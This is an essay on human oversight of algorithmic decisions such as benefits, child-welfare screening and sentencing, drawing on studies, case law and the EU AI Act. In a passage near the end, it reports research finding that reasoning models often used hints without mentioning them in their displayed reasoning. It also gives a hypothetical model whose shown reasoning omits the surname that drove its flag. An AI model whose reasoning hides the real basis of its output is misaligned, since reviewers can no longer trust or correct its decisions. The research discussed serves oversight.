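Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk assessments at sentencing and found that the assessments affected sentences. Doleac (2019), presenting an earlier version of the work, reported that a score just above the "low-risk" cutoff raised a defendant's chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggested that they had aims other than reducing risk. The assessments did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

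Such departures are not necessarily biased, since judges may pursue several aims at sentencing. For example, a judge might spare young offenders prison because they have more time to reform. This leniency would be much harder to defend if the judge extended it mainly to young people from one group.

### The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County

The best evidence that people can reduce a gap between groups comes from staff at the Pennsylvania hotline, where the risk scores were faulty for a time. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the reports that staff chose to investigate with those the tool would have selected by itself, assuming that it would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more out of 20. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20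 percentage points with the tool alone, but was 9 with staff making the decisions.

The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated their calculations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the corrected figures, which also cover what staff did before they had the tool.

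| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone, hypothetical, 2016–2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The staff reduced the ratio between the groups as well as the gap, unlike the reviewer who clears half of the wrong flags in each group. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, while the staff investigated them 1.16 times as often. But the staff's decisions with the tool look very much like their decisions before it, so they may have narrowed the tool's gap largely by continuing to work as they had before.

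The choice of threshold also makes the staff look somewhat better, since the tool's gap at a cutoff of 15 is the second largest of any cutoff between 10 and 20. But Cheng and colleagues found that staff had the smaller gap at the other cutoffs too. Because of the technical fault, some staff who seemed to disagree with the tool before December 2017 had seen a different score from the corrected one the researchers used.

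It is unclear whether narrowing the gap made decisions less accurate. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate. They measured accuracy by whether a child later entered foster care or became the subject of another report, but an investigation can itself change both outcomes. Unequal investigation rates also do not by themselves prove unfairness, because children in one group may be at greater risk.

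To find out how staff had narrowed the gap, the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Most thought the tool scored families too high if they had long histories with public services, and too low if they did not. One caseworker pointed out that people with private insurance see private therapists, whose records the county does not have. One family with many past reports received the maximum score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating.

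Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public services, so allowing for this flaw reduced the racial gap even when staff were not thinking about race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Five caseworkers did consider race, but only to allow for the possibility that people report Black families too readily. These interviews took place three years after the decisions, when staff were using a newer version of the tool, so they provide only possible explanations.

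Software can also help correct its users' bias. In the child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, giving workers access to an algorithm's assessment reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Why the hotline staff did better

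The studies disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff using a tool with the tool alone, while Gaudeul and colleagues compared professionals using AI with professionals deciding without it. By the second comparison, the hotline's result is much less striking, because the gap among staff fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points after they began using the tool.

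What the reviewers knew about each case probably mattered too. Hotline staff knew what the caller had just alleged, and they thought the tool gave it too little weight. Green and Chen's participants saw the facts used to calculate the score, plus the defendant's race and gender. Professionals using the fair model saw the model's inputs, plus the applicant's gender and nationality. In both experiments, the only extra information people had about a case should not have affected their decision.

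Hotline staff also had a specific theory of what was wrong with the tool. Suppose that 200 of the wrong flags in group B arise because the software counts money from relatives abroad as income, an error that never happens in group A. An official who knows about the flaw clears all 200 and then finds half of the remaining wrong flags in each group, which leaves 100 in each. The official has closed the gap without considering anyone's group. An official who tried to close it just by being more generous to group B would treat people differently because of their group, which may be unlawful. Once the agency knows about such a flaw, it can also fix the software.

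At least two people looked at each report to the hotline, and staff often discussed difficult ones with colleagues. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this curbed individual prejudices, though they did not test it. The professionals in the European experiment decided alone. They complained that at work they rarely learned how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would show them patterns they can't see in single cases.

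Reviewers may also reduce a gap by luck, if their own leanings run against the software's and the two partly cancel out. This can happen even if nobody has noticed any bias. If both lean the same way, review widens the gap. Experience does not seem to be enough to prevent this, since the Kentucky judges and the hiring and lending staff were all professionals. The hotline differed from the other settings in so many ways that no one can say which difference mattered most.

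### Fair software and unfair decisions

The final decisions may be biased even if the software treats both groups alike. Suppose the agency improves its software until it wrongly flags 300 people in each group. If officials then clear half of the wrong flags in group A and a quarter in group B, 150 remain in group A and 225 in group B. A test of the software would find no gap, but honest people in group B would be wrongly refused benefits one and a half times as often as those in group A.

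Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, raises this problem in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022). Gillis distinguishes automation, where an algorithm's decision takes effect directly, from assistance, where the algorithm informs a person who decides. Under assistance, the result also depends on that person's beliefs, preferences and interpretation of the output. Yet the rules Gillis examined, including Canada's directive, Washington State's facial recognition law and the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, required a human decision-maker but mostly had the algorithm tested as if it decided alone.

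In a formal model by Gillis, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, removing protected characteristics such as race from an algorithm can fail to reduce the final disparity, or even increase it, if the person who decides is biased. At the benefits agency, for example, software that ignores group membership might give two similar claims, one from each group, a 10 percent risk of fraud. An official who wrongly believes that people in group B cheat more often assumes the software has missed this and treats the group B claim as having a 15 percent risk. If the software had taken group membership into account and still given both claims 10 percent, the official would have had less reason to adjust either figure.

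The model shows what can happen but not how often. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for a related effect and did not find it. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices no more when they used the fair model than when they had no AI, and the fair model removed the gender gap. Leaving out protected characteristics can therefore work even when people make the final choice. But an agency can tell whether it has worked only by measuring the final decisions, so Gillis argues for assessing the human and the algorithm together.

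### Three claims about oversight and fairness

Bias is only one of the ways in which lawyers connect human oversight with fairness. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, identify three claims in the literature:

- **Non-discrimination:** People can counteract a system's bias. This is one reason for having police officers review an AI system's analysis of air passengers before they investigate anyone.
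- **Accountability:** An AI system cannot be held liable, so there must be a person or organisation that can be.
- **Empathy:** A person can understand circumstances that a fixed standard ignores. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that the student is caring for younger siblings, and extend a deadline.

The studies of reviewers and group disparities are most relevant to the claim about non-discrimination, which they support only conditionally. Accountability does not depend on the reviewer noticing bias, because a claimant may be able to hold the agency responsible even if the reviewer misses it. Empathy can help with situational correction, but it can also lead to unequal treatment. The professionals who preferred applicants of their own nationality might well also find it easier to sympathise with them.

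Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. The provider identifies the oversight measures, but the deployer knows where and on whom it will use the system. The Act does not require them to work together on those measures before the system is used. It contains little on how a deployer should organise oversight, does not guarantee reviewers enough time, and does not address the risk that an explanation will make people trust a faulty system more. At the benefits agency, a software company might design a clear override screen without learning that many claimants receive money from relatives abroad.

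The Act also does not specify what a reviewer should count as unfair. Teodorescu and colleagues note that it sets no fairness measure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a reviewer at a company that uses hiring software is not bound by the measure the software's provider chose, and must instead consider EU non-discrimination law. But judges applying that law have relied less on statistics than on context and intuition, so it does not give the reviewer a numerical target.

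In case C-817/19, on the automated screening of air passengers, the EU's Court of Justice held that member states must give "clear and precise rules" to the officials who review individual matches. Telling a benefits official to "prevent discrimination" would hardly meet that standard. A rule on when to treat a transfer from abroad as a gift would come much closer, and the official could apply it to a single file.

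## Does a human reviewer make a decision justified?

A claimant who loses an income will want to know why, and the agency may owe them an answer even if the refusal was correct. Some defenders of human review therefore rest their case on reasons instead of accuracy. Their argument has three steps:

1. Those who hold power over people owe them reasons for how they use it.
2. The output of software is not itself a reason.
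3. A person who reviews the output can supply one.

Even if all three steps are true, they show only that a reviewer can justify a decision, not that the reviewer will. Each step also holds better for some decisions than others.

### Testing the steps

The duty to give reasons has firm support in law. The US Constitution forbids government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) calls giving reasons the minimum this requires, although officials need not give reasons for every decision. Agencies have broken this rule with benefits software. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes systems that cut or ended people's benefits without explanation and kept no audit trail to show why.

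Lazar (2022) offers a philosophical basis for the duty, arguing that power over people is generally permissible only if reasonably competent members of the political community can tell that its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. Those holders must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. Because they owe this explanation to the whole community, an agency might meet part of the demand by publishing how it built, tested and uses its software, without having an official examine each claim.

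Some decisions need little explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light, where a simple description of what happened is enough. An agency can also issue fishing licences automatically, as long as applicants can quickly reach a person if something goes wrong. Pasquale thinks such simple, low-stakes cases are rare, and a refusal of benefits is clearly not one of them.

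The red-light camera also shows that software can sometimes produce a reason. An output that states a fact and the rule it breaks, such as "you earned $950 last month and the limit is $800", gives the claimant something to check and dispute. Suppose instead that the agency's software uses a statistical score to flag 1,500 of the 10,000 claims, and that 900 of the flagged claims are fraudulent and 600 are honest. The agency could truthfully tell every flagged claimant that 60 percent of flagged claims are fraudulent. That is evidence, and a good reason to look into the claim, but none of the 600 honest claimants could answer it, because it alleges nothing that they did. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues more generally that what people want from an explanation may be difficult or impossible to extract from an automated system.

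Software can now write reasons in ordinary prose too. Pasquale describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to use generative AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supply an analysis. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling. The department expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. It is hard to argue that a draft citing the right facts and the right rule contains no reasons, so the objection has to be that nobody responsible for the decision has weighed them.

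Whether a person can give a reason for a decision depends on what they know. Strandburg points out that a court can apply a legal limit on blood alcohol without understanding why the limit was set at that level. But a judge can't sensibly decide whether to depart from a sentencing guideline without understanding the basis for the suggested sentence. An official with an unexplained fraud score is in a similar position to the judge, because they can't tell whether the software has already counted a particular fact in the file.

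*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a broad consensus that human supervision is the key to sound automated decision-making. But an official who approves a decision only because the algorithm's score was high adds no new reason for it. Deeks (2019) argues that judges should then demand some explanation of the algorithm itself.

### Three meanings of "justified"

People who call a decision justified may mean that good reasons for it exist (it is *supported*), that the decider acted on those reasons (it is *reasoned*), or that the person affected accepts it (it is *accepted*). A reasoned decision is always supported, but otherwise a decision can have any one of these properties without the others.

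| At the benefits agency | Supported | Reasoned | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official finds undeclared wages and refuses the claim because of them; the claimant believes that the agency is persecuting people | Yes | Yes | No |
| The official signs without reading; the claimant did hide wages and expected to lose | Yes | No | Yes |
| The official signs without reading; an honest claimant gets a courteous letter and assumes that the agency must be right | No | No | Yes |

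The last case is the most worrying because it produces no complaint, so an agency that judged its reviewers by the number of appeals would count it as a success.

### People who appear to decide but do not

To explain how such cases arise, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish whether a human is in a decision system's loop from whether one appears to be. They count a person as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases, so an official who must sign every refusal but is not allowed to change any does not qualify.

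They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems in which a human appears to decide but does not. A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who won't register a car because the owner's proof of insurance is on a phone instead of on paper. Because the clerk is a person, the owner assumes a good argument might persuade them, but the clerk explains they have no authority to make exceptions.

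A reviewer who has no power to change a decision can still lead people to accept it. An honest claimant tells their story to a sympathetic official and goes home feeling heard, although nothing they said could have changed the refusal. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues see two harms: claimants lose a real opportunity to contest the decision, and the public can't properly debate whether it wants such decisions automated, because they don't look automated.

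Appearances can still have some value. Many patients would prefer to hear a grave prognosis from a person, even if a machine made it. Judges must step aside when they are partial, and also when they only seem partial, because the public might otherwise lose faith in the courts. This rule protects the appearance of fairness in addition to fairness itself, so it offers little support for an official who provides only the appearance.

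### Individual justice

A stronger case for human judgement is that it serves individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully do this. A statistical model generalises from earlier cases, so making it more accurate would not solve the problem. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts predictions whose authority comes from patterns in a population with the law's careful evaluation of an individual.

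Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely on what is easy to quantify and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. If the statute requires "reasonable efforts" to find work but the benefits agency only counts applications, someone who sends 40 copies of one letter does better than someone who prepares three applications carefully.

The usual reply is that officials with discretion treat like cases differently. Two claimants with identical deposits and explanations may get different results because they met different officials. In the bail and sentencing studies, judges with the same formal powers used them very differently. Software at least gives the same answer to the same data, although it also treats different cases alike when the data omit what distinguishes them.

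Giving reasons partly resolves this problem. If an official clears a claimant because the deposit was a loan, the same reason applies to the next claimant whose deposit was a loan. The official had to examine one person's case to discover the loan, but the rule that makes it relevant is general. This supports situational correction but not Binns's stronger claim, because an assessment that involved no generalising would be very hard to justify to anyone else.

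### Reasons made up afterwards

People also rationalise. An official may follow a score because of automation bias, then write plausible reasons for the refusal and sincerely believe them. Nobody can directly check whether those reasons led to the refusal. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, argue that people have an illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones, even though human deciders are often just as opaque. A letter from a person may therefore reassure a claimant more than it should.

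Strandburg answers that this objection misunderstands why the law requires reasons. The law requires them precisely because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Nobody expects the reasons to report accurately what the decider was thinking. They are useful because others can test them. If the letter says the claimant earned $950 at a bakery in March, the claimant can produce a payslip and a court can ask whether the rule on earnings applies.

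This is a good defence of reason-giving, but it weakens the case for a human author. If a reason is valuable because others can test it, a software-drafted reason that passes the same test should be just as valuable. The defence also depends on somebody testing the reasons. In Nevada, according to experts Pasquale cites, a court may not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so an invented fact in an AI draft could go uncorrected on appeal if the referee missed it. Staff of two US federal judges have already used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

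Anyone who insists on a human author must therefore care that the decision is reasoned as well as supported. Pasquale finds a legal basis for this in the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had a statutory duty to consider representations about land that First Nations women held sacred, but relied on a summary. One judge, Justice Burchett, held that the duty required the minister "to apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Assistants could help the minister find the facts and arguments, but could not evaluate them in his place. Pasquale would apply the same standard to AI, so a referee who signed a generated analysis without engaging with the claimant's arguments would not have considered the case.

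British and Australian courts can also intervene when an official relies so heavily on technology that they fail to exercise their own discretion. American law has no such doctrine. It requires agencies to give a satisfactory explanation, which software can draft.

A duty to think is hard to enforce. In a later Australian case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale accepts that a minister need only read the core arguments and the points that could decide the case. The law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" to detect rubber-stamping, but doubts that auditors could define thoughtfulness or verify it easily. A cruder test is how much time the reviewer has for each decision. A Nevada referee with five minutes per ruling could hardly read the transcript, let alone weigh it.

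### What people accept

Several experiments have measured whether a human reviewer makes automated decisions seem more legitimate. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) recruited Americans through an online work platform and had 294 rate decisions by software and 305 rate decisions by people. Each participant read 30 short scenarios about government decisions, such as which potholes to fix, where to send police or which prisoners to parole. The share of mistakes varied from 10 to 50 percent across scenarios. In the software scenarios, the organisation either hired a professional to oversee the decision, told citizens that a program was making it, or did neither. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a scale from −100 to 100.

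| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Software, with a human overseer | 8.9 |
| Software, with notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| People | −8.7 |
| Software, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.4 |

The 35-point gap between software with an overseer and software with no safeguard is almost as large as the gap between software with a 10 percent error rate and software with a 40 percent error rate. Yet the researchers varied the error rate independently of the safeguard, so scenarios with an overseer contained just as many mistakes. They also did not say that the overseer could change anything. Compared with notice alone, an overseer added 19 points for parole and 17 for policing, but made no clear difference for potholes. The effect was large where the stakes were high, which is where a legislature might be most tempted to add a person for show.

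Human overseers helped less when private companies made the decisions. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine similar surveys, with 384 to 538 people each, about decisions such as whom to hire and which insurance claims to pay. Four compared safeguards. Relative to notice alone, a human overseer lowered ratings by 6.5 points in one survey and made no clear difference in the others. The right to appeal to a review board raised ratings by 4.5 points in one survey and 8.3 in another.

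The appeal helped firms most when the outcome was bad. Decisions with a bad outcome averaged −4 in a survey that mentioned no safeguards and 18 in another where the person could appeal. These were separate surveys, so some of the difference may have other causes. An appeal made little difference to a decision based partly on race, which averaged −34 without one and −32 with one.

It is unclear why overseers helped governments and not firms. One possibility is that the government scenarios stated how often the software was wrong, which gave respondents a reason to want someone watching it.

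In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked whether people need a human judge to feel that a procedure is fair. In two experiments, Americans read about disputes over a consumer refund, bail or a criminal sentence. The cases varied in whether the judge was human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. Participants rated human judges as fairer overall. But a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, and participants rated an AI judge that held a hearing about as fair as a human judge who did not.

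Participants seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans were more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that an AI could understand someone's position or give them a voice. If so, the preference could shrink as people learn how accurate the software is. But this analysis was exploratory, and participants only read about hearings before an AI; attending one may feel different.

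Newer evidence from the Netherlands is consistent with the study of government decisions. *Legit or Not?*, a student thesis by Sanchez Velez (2025), reports an experiment in which 164 people considered automated decisions by local government less legitimate without human oversight. They also considered automated decisions less legitimate for complex tasks.

Perceived legitimacy matters because people obey the law partly because they see it as fair, as Chen and colleagues note from earlier research. Such experiments can help an agency predict whether people will accept a procedure, but they can't establish that a decision has good reasons behind it or that anyone read the file. The participants were also judging short descriptions and had lost nothing themselves. The ratings for race show that people withdraw acceptance when they learn of a bad reason, but claimants seldom see what went into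 a score.

### Writing the refusal letter

Suppose an official at the benefits agency receives a flagged claim with a fraud score of 87 out of 100, and the law requires written reasons for any refusal. The official could honestly write that the system rated the claim as high risk, but that would not give the claimant any specific grounds to respond to.

The official could instead search the file for something suspicious and write that the claimant "failed to explain a deposit of $2,000", even though nobody asked about the deposit, which may have been a loan. This letter looks much better, and generative AI could draft it in seconds. A reviewer can test the stated reason by asking whether the official would have refused an unflagged claim on the same facts. If not, the score is the real reason for the refusal, and the letter omits it.

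The official can instead treat the score only as a reason to investigate. They check the payroll records and phone the claimant. If they find undeclared wages, they can state the employer, the dates, the amount and the rule in the letter. If they find nothing, they have no reason to refuse the claim and should pay it.

Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person who only has to justify a decision need not be able to change it. That works as long as good reasons for the decision exist. But if an official has to explain why a claim for payment was refused, finds no good reasons, and can't stop the refusal, they must either admit this to the claimant or make something up. A law that requires genuine reasons in every case must therefore let the official withhold the decision when there are none.

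Even a well-founded letter does not explain why the agency investigated this claimant and not a neighbour. If the software sends twice as many honest people from one group to be investigated as from another, there may be no sound reason for that disparity, even if every refusal is justified. Strandburg describes large decision systems as chains in which some people set the goals, others turn them into criteria and others apply the criteria to cases. Those who chose the data and the cutoff score should give reasons for those choices, perhaps to a regulator or the legislature. The official who writes the letter did not make those choices and usually lacks the information to defend them.

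## Does a human reviewer make a decision comprehensible?

A refusal letter can give a sound reason without telling the claimant how software was involved. Laws that aim at comprehensibility have two separate requirements. The reviewer must understand the software, and the person affected must understand the decision.

A reviewer's understanding usually matters because it helps correct errors. An official at the benefits agency who knows what the software looks at, and where it tends to go wrong, may find more of the wrong flags. If officials caught just as many errors without that knowledge, they would have little need for it. A claimant's understanding can also help with practical tasks, such as preparing an appeal. But it matters even when the refusal is correct and an appeal would fail, because the agency owes people reasons for how it uses its power over them.

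An official can understand the software's output without the claimant understanding the decision, and the reverse can also happen. The official's screen may list every factor behind a fraud score while the claimant gets a one-line refusal. Or a claimant may understand that they earned $950 in a month when the limit was $800, although nobody at the agency knows why the software picked their file.

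### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to select applications for childcare benefits for manual checks. The country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, described the model in a July 2020 report. The model was trained on past applications, both correct and incorrect, and gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. The score depended on several dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications, which could delay payment while they asked parents for documents.

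Those staff could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax authority told the regulator in writing that the employee handling a case does not know why the system selected it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the regulator's report, calls the model a "black box", a system whose inner workings its users cannot see. Yet the model was simple enough to show them. Training it produced a scorecard that listed each indicator and its score. The regulator obtained eight of these scorecards, and the tax authority could have given its own staff the same information.

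A reviewer can seldom tell from a single file that software treats one group worse than another, but a scorecard with an entry for nationality would have made the problem obvious. It is less certain that staff would have objected. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the tax authority investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials who see nothing wrong with such a search may not object to nationality as an indicator either.

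One argument for hiding the software's reasons is that a reviewer who doesn't know them may read the whole file with a more open mind. But the Dutch staff knew that the software had singled out the application, but not why, so they had grounds for suspicion and nothing specific to check.

Parents who asked what they had got wrong, or which document was missing, often received no answer. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* links this to staff not knowing the reasons for a score. That can only partly explain the lack of answers, because an official who noticed a missing signature on a childcare contract could have told the parent without knowing anything about the score.

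The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International attributes the harm partly to the model and partly to harsh rules that turned small administrative mistakes into large debts.

### Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

The obvious remedy is to show reviewers how the software reached its output. Experiments give this idea mixed support.

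In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw its formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The model priced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because it counted bathrooms without comparing them to bedrooms. People who had seen a formula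 corrected this mistake less than people who had not, and the researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

The researchers suspected that the formula overloaded people with information and made them overlook the odd layout. In a later experiment they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public dealing with one kind of mistake, so the result may not apply to trained officials. But it suggests that a warning such as "these wages cover only six weeks" could help a benefits official more than a full list of the software's weights.

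In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each had a chance to correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent. Highlighting the words that led to the AI's answer left the score almost unchanged, at 88 percent.

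That average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which tended to help when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the law school questions but helped them on the book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several later studies in which explanations made people agree with AI whether or not it was correct. It also cites Fok and Weld's (2024) argument that explanations seldom improve the joint performance of people and AI because they don't help people verify the output. At the benefits agency, "irregular income: 30 points" describes how the software weighed a factor but gives the official nothing to verify. If the explanation were "Counted a deposit of $2,000 on 3 March as income", the official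 could check it against the bank statement.

Newer work shows that explanations help more on some tasks than others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles and law school questions, using AI answers that were right 60 percent of the time. On the puzzles, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not measurably improve people's accuracy, although in one experiment it made them more confident. On the law school questions, people who saw a language model's written explanation scored 72.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for people who saw only its answer. They also corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5 percent in the answer-only group.

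This may be because people can check a written argument against a written question more easily than they can check a description of shapes. But each group had only 20 people. Bansal and colleagues, who had about 100 people in each group, found that explanations for the same type of question made people worse at catching errors.

### Reasoning that language models display

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could serve as an explanation for a reviewer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether it helps. They showed five groups of 25 high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most participants could not solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. The table's figures for wrong answers are derived from the other results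 they report.

| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support a milder conclusion about the reasoning. It raised overall accuracy as much as the two-sided arguments did, by leading people to accept more right answers, but they still accepted over half of the wrong ones. Only the two-sided arguments noticeably reduced that share. The groups were so small that five percentage points is about five answers, so the smaller differences could easily be due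 to chance.

The reasoning may not even reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are old, and newer ones may differ. Users also often see less of the reasoning than the researchers did. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of the full reasoning.

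Suppose a language model at the benefits agency flags a claim because of the claimant's foreign surname, but the reasoning it displays mentions only a deposit. The official can still use that reasoning as a list of things to check, and may find that the deposit was a loan. But they can't use it to rule out that the surname mattered.

This complicates the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limits and interpret its output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing for compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had suitable training, or can watch overseers at work and measure how well they detect faulty outputs. The people who saw the apartment formula would probably have passed a test of whether they understood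 the model, but they would have done badly on a test of whether they noticed its mistake.

### What can the person affected find out?

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by scores from a program called EVAAS, which used students' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to their progress. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The district did not check the scores itself, and a teacher who suspected a mistake could not recalculate the score because the software company, SAS, treated the method as a trade secret.

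In May 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, finding that they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. The district settled that October and agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. People had been involved in the dismissals throughout, but managers can't explain a score to a teacher without knowing how it was produced.

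The Houston court thought the proper remedy for such a policy was to drop the policy and leave the company's secrets alone. EU law instead tries to get an explanation from the company. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

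A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK was not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that CK's credit was very good, so it did little to explain the refusal.

The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. A company may not refuse to give one because its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far the result would have changed if the data about them had been different.

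Suppose the benefits agency's software flags any claim that scores above 80. It gives one claim 87, including 12 points because the claimant moved house a second time within a year. The agency could tell the claimant that with only one move, the claim would have scored 75 and the software would not have flagged it. The claimant could then check the number of moves or object that moving house is a poor sign of fraud.

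If the agency's supplier says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the claimant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled that a blanket exclusion was unlawful. The claimant may therefore have to rely on a judge to confirm that the explanation matches the real calculation.

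### When adding a person removes the right

Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this information only for decisions that Article 22 covers, which are those based solely on automated processing. If an official at the benefits agency examines each flag and decides independently, the claimant may lose the right to an explanation of the software. The SCHUFA judgment limits this effect, because a score counts as an automated decision if the official draws strongly on it. Even so, a human-in-the-loop requirement can make the software's part in a decision harder for the claimant to understand.

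Other laws avoid this problem by covering decisions that people make with software:

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it cover decisions by an official who uses software? | What the information must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | Guaranteed only if the official draws strongly on the output | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
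| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Yes | The system's capabilities and limits, and how to interpret its output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Yes | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| French administrative law | The person affected | Yes | The algorithm's contribution, the data and their sources, the parameters and weights applied to the person, and the operations carried out |

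Article 13 of the AI Act helps the reviewer understand the system by requiring providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But an agency might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that the software selected the claim for investigation and that an official then found undeclared wages. The article does not clearly entitle the claimant to know why the software selected the claim.

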